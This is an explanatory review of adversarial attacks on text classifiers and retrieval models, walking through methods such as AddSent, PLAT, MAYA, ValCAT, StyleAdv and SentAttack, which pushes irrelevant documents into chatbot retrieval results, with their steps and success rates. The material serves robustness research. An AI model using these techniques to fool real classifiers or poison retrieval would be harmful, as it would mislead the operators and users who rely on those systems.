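A low count of changed words doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives, since changing "two hours" to "two weeks" alters one word in 16 but turns the tenant's compliment into a complaint. The second condition matters more because it lets a program match each new word with an old one and check the pair, although this check is unreliable, as the previous section showed.

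A rewrite breaks the pairing between original and replacement words, so the number of changed words no longer indicates how much the meaning has changed. Moving the boiler clause to the end of the tenant's sentence keeps the meaning but gives an edit distance of 16 out of 16, the same as replacing every word. A limit loose enough to allow this move would also allow almost any other sentence of the same length, while a stricter limit would forbid the move but still allow the "two weeks" edit.

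RewritingSampler can change the facts in a text. One news item reported that the Czech Republic's three mobile operators had been fined a total of $1.7 million for breaking competition rules. The rewritten version falsely said that three large operators were fined an average of $3.2 billion for breaking banking rules. The program guarded against deleting names but not against changing numbers. A reader would probably still put both versions under the same topic, so the label may well still be correct.

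The more an attack rewrites, the less its output overlaps with the original text. On Yelp reviews, Lei and colleagues measured an average edit distance of 0.11 for TextFooler, 0.17 for their own phrase-level attack and 0.96 for StyleAdv, which rewrites the whole text in another style. They warn that phrase-level and word-level attacks are not directly comparable on this measure, because replacing a phrase changes more words.

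An attacker can restore some of the original wording after rewriting a sentence. *R&R* (2021) describes an attack that alternates between rewriting a sentence and undoing some of the edits. Once a rewritten sentence fools the classifier, the attack finds the smallest set of edits separating it from the original and reverses each one that the misclassification doesn't depend on. This removes unnecessary changes, but it can't remove a change that distorts the meaning if the attack needs it to succeed. Attacks therefore need a constraint other than a word count to protect the meaning. RewritingSampler uses a minimum similarity score and a cap on perplexity.

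### Adding a sentence instead

Insertion avoids most of this problem because it leaves the original words alone. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) groups adding, deleting and paraphrasing sentences together as sentence-level attacks, but adding and paraphrasing need very different validity checks. Someone has to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, while for an insertion they need to check only whether the added sentence changes the correct answer.

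*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the first well-known insertion attack. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and accurate paraphrases were hard to generate. Instead, they added a sentence to the end of a Wikipedia paragraph and had a model answer a question about the paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

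Their main method, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it is about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement with about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
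4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar, each separately, and three more discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one of them at random and so needs no access to the model. Jia and Liang tested both on sixteen published models and on people, with each human answer decided by a majority of three crowdworkers. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one:

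| Added text | Average F1 of sixteen models | F1 of human readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 79.5 |

Much of the 13-point human drop under AddSent is due to chance. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five attempts, and with five attempts someone is likely to make a mistake even on an unaltered paragraph. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely. AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison, with people losing 3.4 points and the models almost 29.

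Jia and Liang also tried adding ten words in any order, which they chose with a search that repeatedly queried the model. The resulting gibberish was full of words from the question and reduced the average F1 of four models to 6.7. Anyone looking for tampering would probably notice the added words, but the correct answer was still in place.

Insertion and rewriting exploit opposite weaknesses. A rewrite works when a model reacts to a change that doesn't matter, whereas Jia and Liang's insertions worked because the models missed differences that did, such as that between the Super Bowl and the "Champ Bowl". Fixing one weakness could leave the other in place.

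Fixing this weakness was harder than it first seemed. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and distrust the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varied the position and the fake answers during training. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) instead made small changes to a model's internal word vectors during training. The resulting BERT model did better under AddSent, but mostly because it had improved on ordinary questions. All of these models are now very old, so their scores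 are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

Sentence insertion suits attacks on reading comprehension because an attacker can add any number of irrelevant sentences to a paragraph without changing the correct answer to a question. It suits attacks on review classifiers less well, since a sentence that changes the classifier's prediction may also change how a person would label the review.

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses insertion to attack document retrieval. Many chatbots first search a collection for documents relevant to the user's question, and a language model then writes an answer from the top few. The attack tries to get an irrelevant document into those top results. In the paper's example, the question is which electric car brand sells best worldwide, and the attacker wants the system to retrieve a document about the Chinese carmaker NIO.

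In SentAttack, the attacker sees only the ten documents that the system returns for each query. The attacker submits these documents as new queries to collect many more, then uses them to train a copy of the retrieval model. Next, the attacker gathers documents relevant to the target question, sorts them into clusters, and joins one representative document from each of five clusters to the target document, which gives five candidates. Finally, the attacker uses the copy's gradients to guide synonym swaps throughout the joined text. SentAttack therefore combines insertion with word substitution, although its name suggests a sentence-level attack.

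Wei and colleagues tested it with 300 queries from a collection of real web searches. The table gives the share of target documents that reached the top ten, according to where they had ranked before:

| Method | Ranked 101 to 200 | Ranked 201 to 1,000 | Ranked below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining documents only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Synonym swaps only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| Both (SentAttack) | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |
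| MCARA, an earlier attack | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% |

Insertion alone was the weakest method in every column. But for the lowest-ranked documents, combining insertion with synonym swaps did better than the two methods' separate gains added together. Wei and colleagues think the joined document gives the synonym swaps a better starting point. The joined document also has more words to swap, which might explain some of the gain.

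The retrieval model is less clearly making a mistake here. After the joining step, the document contains material about the question, so a person might also call it more relevant than before. Wei and colleagues checked fluency and grammar, but not whether readers would still consider the document irrelevant, which is what matters under the strict definition of an adversarial text.

Many retrieval systems also have a second model that reorders the results, and this model undid much of the attack. Wei and colleagues gave it lists of 100 documents and emphasise that up to 13.5% of the altered documents finished in the top ten, though a random order would put 10% there. The altered documents that had started below rank 1,000 finished at position 89.7 on average, and only 4.9% of them reached the top ten.

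## How does a phrase-level attack work?

Lei and colleagues gave the name PLAT (Phrase-Level Textual Adversarial Attack) to the attack that altered the chowder review. It replaces one phrase at a time and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so it has more freedom than TextFooler but less than an attack that rewrites whole sentences. PLAT and a similar attack, ValCAT, date from 2022, and two related attacks, CLARE and MAYA, date from 2021. Researchers tested all four on BERT and other small classifiers of that period, so the success rates below are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on current models.

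### Choosing a phrase

PLAT begins with a parser, a program that divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. In "The quality of the food has really plummeted over the past year", the noun phrase "the past year" sits inside "over the past year", which sits inside the verb phrase "plummeted over the past year". PLAT lists every phrase that belongs to one of twelve grammatical types and is at most four levels deep in the tree, counted from the words up ($d = 4$). With words as the first level and their parts of speech as the second, "the past year" has three levels and "over the past year" has four, so both qualify. "Plummeted over the past year" has five, so PLAT leaves it out. A phrase can also be a single word, such as "really".

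The depth limit keeps the changes small. Raising it to 25 increased success on Yelp reviews only from 98.4% to 98.7%, but the edit distance grew from 0.17 to 0.22. Lowering it to 2 cut success to 27.4%, probably because the only item on PLAT's list with two levels is a single proper noun, and few restaurant reviews depend on proper nouns. Lei and colleagues write that the depth limit only slightly affects success, which is true for limits of 4 or more.

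PLAT then masks every word of each phrase in turn and ranks the phrases by how far this lowers the probability of the correct class. TextFooler ranks words in much the same way, but it deletes each word instead of masking it.

### Filling the blank

A masked language model such as BERT predicts one word per mask, so an attacker using it to replace a phrase must choose the new phrase's length in advance. PLAT instead uses BART, a model trained to restore damaged text. BART can fill a single blank with any number of words based on the text on both sides, a technique called blank infilling.

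Starting with the most important phrase, PLAT repeats four steps:

1. Replace the phrase with one blank and sample $N = 5{,}000$ fillings from BART, each at most three tokens longer than the old phrase ($l = 3$).
2. Discard the fillings that fail a label filter, described below.
3. Put each remaining filling into the text, query the victim model, and keep the filling that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
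4. Stop if the prediction has flipped. If not, move on to the next phrase that doesn't overlap with one already changed, and give up after 11 rounds.

BART actually rewrites the entire sentence around the blank, so PLAT also throws away any output in which the surrounding words have changed.

PLAT changed the opening of one review from "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". A person reads the new sentence as strong praise, but the classifier switched its prediction to negative. Synonym swaps could not have produced this sentence. In the same review, CLARE changed "love" to "hate", which reversed the meaning.

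However, BART's input doesn't include the phrase being replaced. It has only a blank before "at this out of the way place", and "I had nothing but fun" fits there as well as "Excellent food" does. Nothing in this step keeps the new phrase close in meaning to the old one.

The attack's success rate on Yelp was 83.7% with 50 fillings per phrase and 92.2% with 100, and it levelled off at about 500. Lei and colleagues still chose 5,000 because the extra fillings reduce the amount of changed text.

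This takes many queries. Eleven rounds of 5,000 fillings could take 55,000, although the actual number must be much lower because the filter removes some fillings and most attacks presumably end early. Lei and colleagues don't report query counts. Even the 500 fillings at which success levels off could require hundreds of queries for a single phrase, and the operator of a real service might well notice.

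### A filter for the label

PLAT tries to preserve validity with a filter that tests whether a new phrase is more typical of the correct class than of any other class. Most other attacks use a similarity score instead.

To build the filter, Lei and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, to predict masked words in labelled text, where each text began with a marker for its class. The model's predictions therefore depend on the class. For example, it should predict "watery" more often after the marker for negative reviews than after the marker for positive ones.

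Let $b$ be a filling made up of the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_m$. PLAT masks each token in turn, looks up the probability that the model gives it under class $y$, and multiplies the results:

$$L(x, b, y) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P_y(z_k \mid \text{the new text with } z_k \text{ masked})$$

It then divides by the highest value that any other class gives:

$$R(x, b, y) = \frac{L(x, b, y)}{\max_{y' \neq y} L(x, b, y')}$$

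PLAT keeps a filling only if $R$ is at least 1.

The chowder review makes a good test, because CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared" while PLAT produced "also somewhat plummeted". PLAT probably replaced only the word "really", but the comparison is easier if the blank covers "really plummeted" in both cases. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Filling | $L$ for negative reviews | $L$ for positive reviews | $R$ |
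|---|---|---|---|
| "really soared" | 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 | 0.17 |
| "also somewhat plummeted" | 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.0006 | 0.06 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00012 | 5 |

The filter rejects "really soared" because people write it more often in positive reviews, and it accepts "also somewhat plummeted". The accepted phrase has a lower $L$ for negative reviews than the rejected one, but only because its $L$ is a product of three probabilities instead of two. Taking the ratio largely cancels this effect, since a longer phrase has a lower $L$ in every class.

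PLAT in effect searches for phrases on which two models disagree. For a negative review, the filter must score the phrase as more typical of negative reviews, while the victim model must classify the review containing it as positive. When this happens, the filter may be wrong, and with a threshold of 1, a phrase passes even if its score leans only very slightly towards the correct class. Lei and colleagues tried thresholds of up to 100, but the stricter ones lowered the success rate, led to more changes and made the text worse.

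The formula also never compares the new phrase with the old one, so the filter can protect the label but can't ensure that the meaning stays the same. "The quality of the food has made me ill over the past year" would very likely pass because it suits a negative review even better than the original does, but the customer never said the food made them ill.

To test the filter, Lei and colleagues trained new classifiers only on PLAT's altered Yelp reviews, each with its original label. If PLAT had often reversed the sentiment, many of these labels would be wrong and the new classifiers should do worse on ordinary reviews. Their accuracy was 88.8% when PLAT used the filter and 87.3% when it didn't. When the training data also included the original reviews, the figures were 89.2% and 88.6%. These differences are small, so either PLAT rarely reversed the sentiment even without the filter, or the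 classifiers could tolerate many wrong labels. More directly, human judges found that PLAT preserved the sentiment more often than CLARE or MAYA did.

The filter also needs plenty of labelled text from the same domain. An attacker can easily get this for restaurant reviews, but perhaps not for a company's private spam filter.

### How well PLAT did

Lei and colleagues ran PLAT and four other attacks on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. AG News is a collection of news items in four topics, and QNLI consists of questions paired with sentences that may or may not answer them. Each cell gives the success rate against BERT, followed by the edit distance:

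| Attack | Yelp | AG News | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5%, 0.11 | 65.5%, 0.29 | 58.6%, 0.15 | 57.8%, 0.19 |
| CLARE | 97.3%, 0.07 | 68.0%, 0.09 | 86.2%, 0.10 | 82.6%, 0.15 |
| MAYA | 97.0%, 0.43 | 94.2%, 0.64 | 92.8%, 0.40 | 78.6%, 0.40 |
| StyleAdv | 90.1%, 0.96 | 79.6%, 0.97 | 72.5%, 0.96 | 67.3%, 0.95 |
| PLAT | 98.4%, 0.17 | 95.7%, 0.34 | 96.6%, 0.20 | 92.4%, 0.25 |

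PLAT had the highest success rate on every dataset and changed far less of the text than MAYA or StyleAdv. Its lead over CLARE was almost 28 percentage points on AG News but only 1.1 points, or about ten reviews, on Yelp. On Yelp, CLARE also changed less than half as much of each text as PLAT did.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces CLARE, which also fills in blanks, but with one word at a time. It can replace a word, insert one or merge neighbouring words, so each edit changes the length of the text by at most one word. A masked language model supplies the new word, and a similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder is used to rule out candidates that differ too much in meaning from the original.

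CLARE may have worked so much better on Yelp than on AG News mainly because news items contain many clues to their topic. A story about the surface of Jupiter's largest moon is full of scientific words, and changing one or two leaves the rest to indicate the topic. Length might also play a part, because the news items average only 46 words and the Yelp reviews 130, so the news items offer fewer places to attack. But length seems a weaker explanation, because CLARE succeeded on 86.2% of the longer sentences in MNLI, which average just 23 words.

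PLAT got around this by changing names. In that story, it replaced "Jet Propulsion Lab" with "JPL-Caltech STOCKHOLM". "STOCKHOLM" looks like the place name at the start of a foreign report, and the classifier changed the story's label from science to world news. Proper nouns made up 27.0% of the phrases that PLAT changed in AG News.

CLARE's similarity filter may also contribute to the gap. PLAT has no equivalent, so it can use phrases that CLARE would have to reject. If Lei and colleagues had run both attacks with the same filter, the table would be better evidence of the advantage of phrases over words.

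Noun phrases were the most common target on all four datasets, making up 39.9% of the changed phrases on Yelp and more than half on the others. Lei and colleagues conclude that noun phrases are the most vulnerable kind. But noun phrases are also very common in English, so it's hard to tell whether PLAT changed them disproportionately often without knowing what share of the available phrases they make up.

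### What replacing phrases adds

Lei and colleagues ran a nearly fair comparison of phrases and words by using TextFooler's word replacement in place of PLAT's phrase replacement. The success rate on Yelp fell from 98.4% to 97.7%, and the edit distance fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

On Yelp, adding phrases raised the success rate by less than one percentage point and nearly doubled the amount of changed text. But it also improved the quality of the text. The full version introduced an average of 0.33 grammatical errors per text, compared with 0.68 for the word-level version, and its text was more fluent by the automatic measure.

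The test isn't quite fair, because the swap also changed the source of the candidates. The full version gets phrases from BART, while the word-level version gets synonyms from word vectors, so better grammar might be due to BART rather than to the use of phrases. The word-level version also beat the original TextFooler, which had succeeded on 94.5% of the same reviews, so the swap must have left in place something that made the attack stronger, perhaps the more permissive filter.

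Yelp was also the wrong dataset for this test, because every version of PLAT succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the success rate can't show which parts matter. Replacing BART with GPT-2 gave 98.7%, replacing it with another infilling model, T5, gave 98.4%, and letting PLAT attack any part of the parse tree instead of only phrases gave 98.2%. Lei and colleagues take this last result as evidence that phrases make better targets, but the difference is 0.2 points, or about two reviews. The same test on AG News, where the word-level attacks were nearly 30 points behind, would have been far more informative, but Lei and colleagues report it only for Yelp.

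### MAYA: paraphrasing the parts

*Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) had already introduced MAYA, an attack that combines changes to words, phrases and whole sentences. Like PLAT, MAYA starts with a parser. PLAT then blanks out a phrase and uses BART to fill the gap, while MAYA gives the phrase to three paraphrasing programs. One translates it into another language and back, another changes its style, and the third is a version of T5 trained on paraphrases.

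MAYA does this for every phrase and for the whole sentence. It uses LanguageTool to reject candidates with more grammatical errors than the original, and a sentence encoder to favor the paraphrase closest in meaning. It also masks each word in turn to measure the effect on the classifier. If a paraphrase flips the prediction, MAYA stops. Otherwise it keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most and starts again from the new text. When that change is a masked word, MAYA gets ten replacements from BERT and uses WordNet to remove antonyms.

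The paraphrasing programs receive the old phrase, which should help preserve its meaning, but not the sentence around it. MAYA's version of the chowder review, for example, contains "has really last year was a big one for the fall". Apparently a program paraphrased "plummeted over the past year" as if it were a complete statement, and MAYA put the result back in the middle of the sentence.

MAYA checks grammar, picks the most similar paraphrase and discards texts with too many modifications, so Lei and colleagues are unfair to claim that it has no restrictions like PLAT's and can distort a text arbitrarily. However, its similarity check is weak because it sets no minimum score, so a bad paraphrase can get through if the others are worse.

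The two groups also got different results for grammar, though both used LanguageTool. Chen and colleagues found slightly fewer errors in MAYA's texts than in the originals, while Lei and colleagues counted an average of 5.23 additional errors per Yelp review. Some of MAYA's printed outputs have doubled full stops and names without capital letters. If one group corrected these before counting, that could explain part of the difference.

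Against BERT, Chen and colleagues measured these success rates and average numbers of queries:

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.4%, 99 queries | 84.7%, 96 queries | 88.7%, 216 queries |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4%, 81 queries | 82.1%, 115 queries | 81.3%, 181 queries |
| MAYA | 98.8%, 71 queries | 91.7%, 76 queries | 93.1%, 203 queries |
| MAYA with a trained agent | 94.4%, 18 queries | 85.4%, 27 queries | 81.0%, 42 queries |

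The agent in the last row is a BERT model that learned to predict which candidate MAYA would choose, so that the attacker doesn't have to test every candidate on the victim. Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate MAYA by running MAYA against a local copy of the victim and recording MAYA's choice in each situation as the right answer. During training the agent followed its own choices instead of MAYA's, which exposed it to the situations its mistakes led to.

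On SST-2, this cut the number of queries by about three quarters and lowered the success rate by 4.4 percentage points. Training explains only part of this result, because an untrained agent, which chose more or less at random, still succeeded 74.2% of the time with 31 queries. The attacker also has to guess the victim model's type to train a local copy. A wrong guess made little difference, as an agent trained against BERT succeeded on 94.9% of texts against RoBERTa, compared with 95.2% for one trained against RoBERTa.

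Chen and colleagues also built a version of the attack for victim models that return only a label. Without probabilities, the attack can't measure which replacement for a masked word comes closest to changing the label, so if none of them changes it, the attack keeps the one that makes the sentence least similar to the original. This may be a sensible way to find errors, but it favours the words most likely to change the meaning.

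MAYA provides some of the best evidence that changing only phrases is much less effective than changing only words, but that adding phrase changes to word changes helps. When Chen and colleagues restricted MAYA to paraphrasing phrases, its success rate on SST-2 fell from 98.8% to 51.9%. BERT-Attack, which changes only words, reached 90.4%.

This seems to contradict PLAT's results, where phrases did slightly better than words. The results probably differ because MAYA chooses from only a few paraphrases of each phrase, whereas PLAT chooses from thousands of fillings. When PLAT had only ten fillings, it succeeded 38.8% of the time. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but both results fit the idea that a larger search space helps only an attacker who can sample enough of it. PLAT also counts single words such as "really" as phrases, so part of its success comes from changes that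 MAYA would class as word-level.

### ValCAT: sliding windows

*ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) works without a parser. It slides windows of one, two and three words along the text and measures how much the prediction changes when each window is hidden. These windows can cross grammatical boundaries. T5 then generates phrases for the most important positions, each at most two words longer than the original. ValCAT can replace the words in the window with a new phrase or insert the phrase before them.

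In a news item about the technology company Lucent, ValCAT changed "yesterday posted" to "recently reported" and added "IT" before "Technologies", which changed the item's classification from business to technology. These edits barely alter the meaning. An edit to an MNLI example alters it much more, replacing "The air tasted like molten metal" with "The air tasted nothing like air".

Unlike PLAT, ValCAT sets a minimum similarity score and a cap on the share of changed words. These are 0.8 and 40% for Yelp and AG News, but a looser 0.6 and 60% for MNLI, which helps explain how the mention of molten metal could disappear. If several candidates flip the prediction, ValCAT chooses the most similar one, while PLAT chooses the most damaging.

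On Yelp, ValCAT succeeded on 93.1% of reviews, compared with 79.5% for BERT-Attack and 71.8% for TextFooler. On AG News the figures were 62.6%, 49.7% and 52.5%. Comparisons between papers, such as ValCAT's 62.6% against PLAT's 95.7%, are very weak evidence of which attack is better, because one attack's success rate can vary by 36 points on the same dataset. TextFooler's success rate on AG News against BERT is 88.7% in Chen and colleagues' paper, 65.5% in Lei and colleagues' and 52.5% in Deng and colleagues'.

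Deng and colleagues also measured how much each kind of change contributes, using Yelp reviews:

| Permitted changes | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one word with a phrase | 87.9% | 340 |
| Replace two words with a phrase | 86.1% | 325 |
| Replace three words with a phrase | 80.7% | 266 |
| Replace one or two words | 91.7% | 431 |
| Replace one, two or three words | 90.8% | 490 |
| Insert a phrase only | 86.4% | 799 |
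| All of the above | 93.1% | 673 |

Replacing a single word with a phrase worked better than BERT-Attack, which replaces single words with single words, and took fewer queries (340 against 449). Attacking longer stretches of text added much less, and allowing stretches of up to three words even lowered success slightly. Deng and colleagues suggest that long replacements use up the permitted number of changes too quickly. Most of ValCAT's advantage may therefore come from being able to insert more words than it removes, though T5 may also generate better words than BERT does.

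Deng and colleagues had five people rate 100 news items. For fluency and grammar, ValCAT's texts scored 3.37 out of 5, BERT-Attack's 2.98 and the originals 3.97. For closeness in meaning, ValCAT scored 3.92 and BERT-Attack 3.41. The raters gave the correct topic for 63% of ValCAT's texts, 62% of BERT-Attack's and 65% of the originals. Because they misjudged about a third of the unaltered items, this comparison can easily miss cases where an attack changed the correct topic. The sample contained only items on which both attacks had caused the same wrong prediction, so many of them may have been borderline before the attacks.

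In 2021, Guo, Zhang and colleagues published VL-Attack in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*. It inserts, deletes and replaces single tokens, and over several steps it can turn a text into one of any length. ValCAT followed a year later, by which time MAYA had also paraphrased whole phrases. Deng and colleagues call ValCAT the first variable-length attack on language models, which is true only if they mean the first to replace arbitrary runs of words in one step.

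VL-Attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.4% to 3.5% by editing only 1.3% of the tokens. But it needs access to the victim model's internals, and the model must have been trained with a special blank token that it learns to ignore. VL-Attack compares words with this token to decide what to insert or delete. Few attackers will be able to add the token during training, so the attack is more useful to developers testing their own models.

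### Later work

Several later papers built on parts of these attacks but did not replace phrases as PLAT does. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduces PDBS, an attack that uses beam search instead of greedy search and considers the probabilities of all classes, not only the correct one. The paper reports success rates up to 19.5 points higher than those of the best earlier attacks.

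*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a white-box attack in which a language model writes the whole altered text. Its example is "I love that it keeps the wine cold", from a product review. A multilingual version of CLARE changed this to "I not love that it keeps the wine cold", which is ungrammatical and reverses the opinion. The paper's attack produced "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!", which reads naturally and is still favourable but drops "I love". The CLARE version had the higher similarity score, 0.96 against 0.82.

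*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) discusses CLARE as a model for producing fluent text, but applies the idea to inserted phrases. A universal trigger is a short phrase that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different texts. An older trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", changed a classifier's label for an enthusiastic film review from positive to negative. Any reader would notice those three words, and the newer paper tries to find triggers that read more naturally.

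## How does a sentence-level attack work?

PLAT samples thousands of candidates for each phrase, but a whole sentence has too many possible versions for that. Sentence-level attacks therefore usually start with a program that can already paraphrase. Ordinary paraphrases fool a classifier only some of the time, so the attacker can generate several and pick one that works, change the sentence in small steps and score each change, or retrain the paraphraser until its output tends to fool the classifier.

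The attacks in this section date from 2018 to 2024 and again targeted small, older classifiers. An attacker today might prompt a large language model to rewrite the sentence, but would still have to find a version that fools the target model.

### Picking a paraphrase

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues introduced SCPN, a paraphraser that lets the user choose the grammatical form of the output, in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018). They trained it on pairs of English sentences from a collection of over 50 million. In each pair, one sentence came from an English text and the other was machine-translated from the Czech version of that text. A parser labelled each sentence's structure, and SCPN learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other and the desired structure.

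Users pick a template, which is only the top two levels of a parse tree, instead of supplying the full tree. The template for "She drove home" is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One model expands the template into a full tree, and a second model writes a paraphrase to fit it. For example, a template that begins with a prepositional phrase turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". This change made a sentiment classifier mislabel the sentence.

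Some templates don't suit some sentences. When SCPN was used to turn "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question, it produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A filter removes paraphrases that share too few words with the original or have too low a similarity score, but it misses some bad ones. Of 100 filtered paraphrases, human judges rated 62.3% as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases.

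The attack itself is very simple. It picks ten templates at random from a list of twenty common ones, writes a paraphrase for each, and checks whether any of them fools the classifier. The victim's answers play no part in choosing the templates, so this is a blind attack. Iyyer and colleagues compared it with plain back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back and also gets ten tries. They tested both on film reviews (SST) and on SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences. "Valid" is the share of a sample of successful texts that crowdworkers gave the original label:

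| Paraphraser | SST, fooled | SST, valid | SICK, fooled | SICK, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how often each method produced a valid adversarial text: 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation on SST, and 26% and 17% on SICK. Both paraphrasers come from the same translation data and had the same number of tries, but back-translation mostly swaps words and keeps the syntax. The difference is therefore fairly good evidence that changing the syntax exposes errors that changing words doesn't. However, back-translation is a weak stand-in for a word substitution attack, because it doesn't target the victim model's weak points as TextFooler does.

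Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, changed the style of a text instead of its syntax. Their attack, StyleAdv, uses an existing program called STRAP that works in two stages. It first paraphrases the sentence into neutral wording, which removes most of the original style. A second model, one for each target style, then rewrites the neutral version as a tweet, a Bible verse, a romantic poem, a song lyric or a line of Shakespeare. In the paper's example of Bible style, "This is an infuriating film" became "How dreadful this movie is", and the classifier called it positive. (The new version doesn't sound very biblical.)

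StyleAdv submits the paraphrases one by one. If several fool the victim, it keeps the one with the highest similarity score. If none does, it can generate new paraphrases with a different random seed and try again until it reaches a limit on queries. Qi and colleagues measured these success rates on film reviews (SST-2), posts labelled as hateful or clean, and news items:

| Attack and victim | SST-2 | Hate speech | AG News |
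|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN against BERT | 52.8% | 6.6% | 33.0% |
| StyleAdv against BERT | 91.5% | 51.3% | 58.4% |
| StyleAdv against ALBERT | 95.5% | 59.0% | 80.7% |
| StyleAdv against DistilBERT | 96.2% | 31.0% | 89.5% |

StyleAdv's texts were more fluent than SCPN's by automatic measures. In attacks on BERT using SST-2, StyleAdv's texts averaged 1.15 grammatical errors, compared with 3.20 for SCPN's.

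Qi and colleagues chose style because it shouldn't affect the correct label. A Bible verse can be as negative as a tweet, and they write that STRAP preserves sentiment. They also report that StyleAdv beat the rival attacks on validity, but *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) contradicts this. Three people judged whether adversarial film reviews kept the sentiment of the original. By majority vote, 32.2% of StyleAdv's texts passed, compared with 51.5% of SCPN's.

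These percentages are very imprecise because the test had only 31 texts from StyleAdv and 33 from SCPN. Kassem and Saad were also comparing both attacks with their own. But 10 out of 31 is a very poor result for a method that is supposed to preserve sentiment. In many of StyleAdv's successful attacks on film reviews, the classifier may have labelled the new text correctly.

Selection may be part of the explanation. StyleAdv keeps only paraphrases that change the classifier's prediction, and a paraphrase that accidentally reverses the sentiment is very likely to change it. StyleAdv could therefore have this problem even if STRAP preserves the sentiment of most sentences. The more paraphrases an attack tries, the more of these accidental reversals it will find. StyleAdv also rewrites almost everything, as the comparison with PLAT showed, so little of the original wording is left to preserve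 the sentiment.

### Longer texts

A document with several sentences poses a further problem, because the attacker has to decide which sentences to paraphrase and can't try every combination. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, use a greedy search. (This is a different Lei from the one who introduced PLAT.) Their attack works as follows:

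1. Generate up to 15 paraphrases of each sentence with an existing program, and discard those that differ too much in meaning by an automatic measure.
2. Try the paraphrases in the document and keep the version that gives the wrong class the highest probability.
3. Repeat until that probability reaches 70% or the attack has used up its limit on paraphrased sentences. This limit is 20% for Yelp reviews and news, and 60% for emails.
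4. If the probability is still below 70%, replace up to 20% of the words with synonyms.

In one Yelp review, a dog owner praised a groomer and wrote, "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates". The attack changed this to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", and the classifier's prediction switched from 100% positive to 100% negative.

Greedy search can go wrong by committing too early to a change that looks good. Lei and colleagues show that under certain conditions the damage is limited. Let $f(S)$ be the highest probability of the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only the sentences or words in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, for any sets $X \subseteq Y$ and any sentence or word $i$ outside $Y$,

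$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \ \ge\ f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y)$$

Each further change adds less the more the attacker has already changed. For functions with this property, a greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

The proof covers only two very simplified networks, one of which has a single hidden unit. The LSTM in the experiments had 512 hidden units, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Two edits might also do nothing separately but fool a classifier together, in which case $f$ is not submodular.

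The table compares the attack with an earlier greedy attack that replaces only words but may change up to 50% of them. Lei and colleagues reimplemented the earlier attack with their own synonyms. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Texts and classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | After words only | After sentences and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, convolutional network | 93.1% | 70.5% | 35.4% |
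| Fake news, LSTM | 93.3% | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Spam, convolutional network | 99.1% | 63.5% | 48.6% |
| Spam, LSTM | 99.7% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Yelp, convolutional network | 93.6% | 41.2% | 23.1% |
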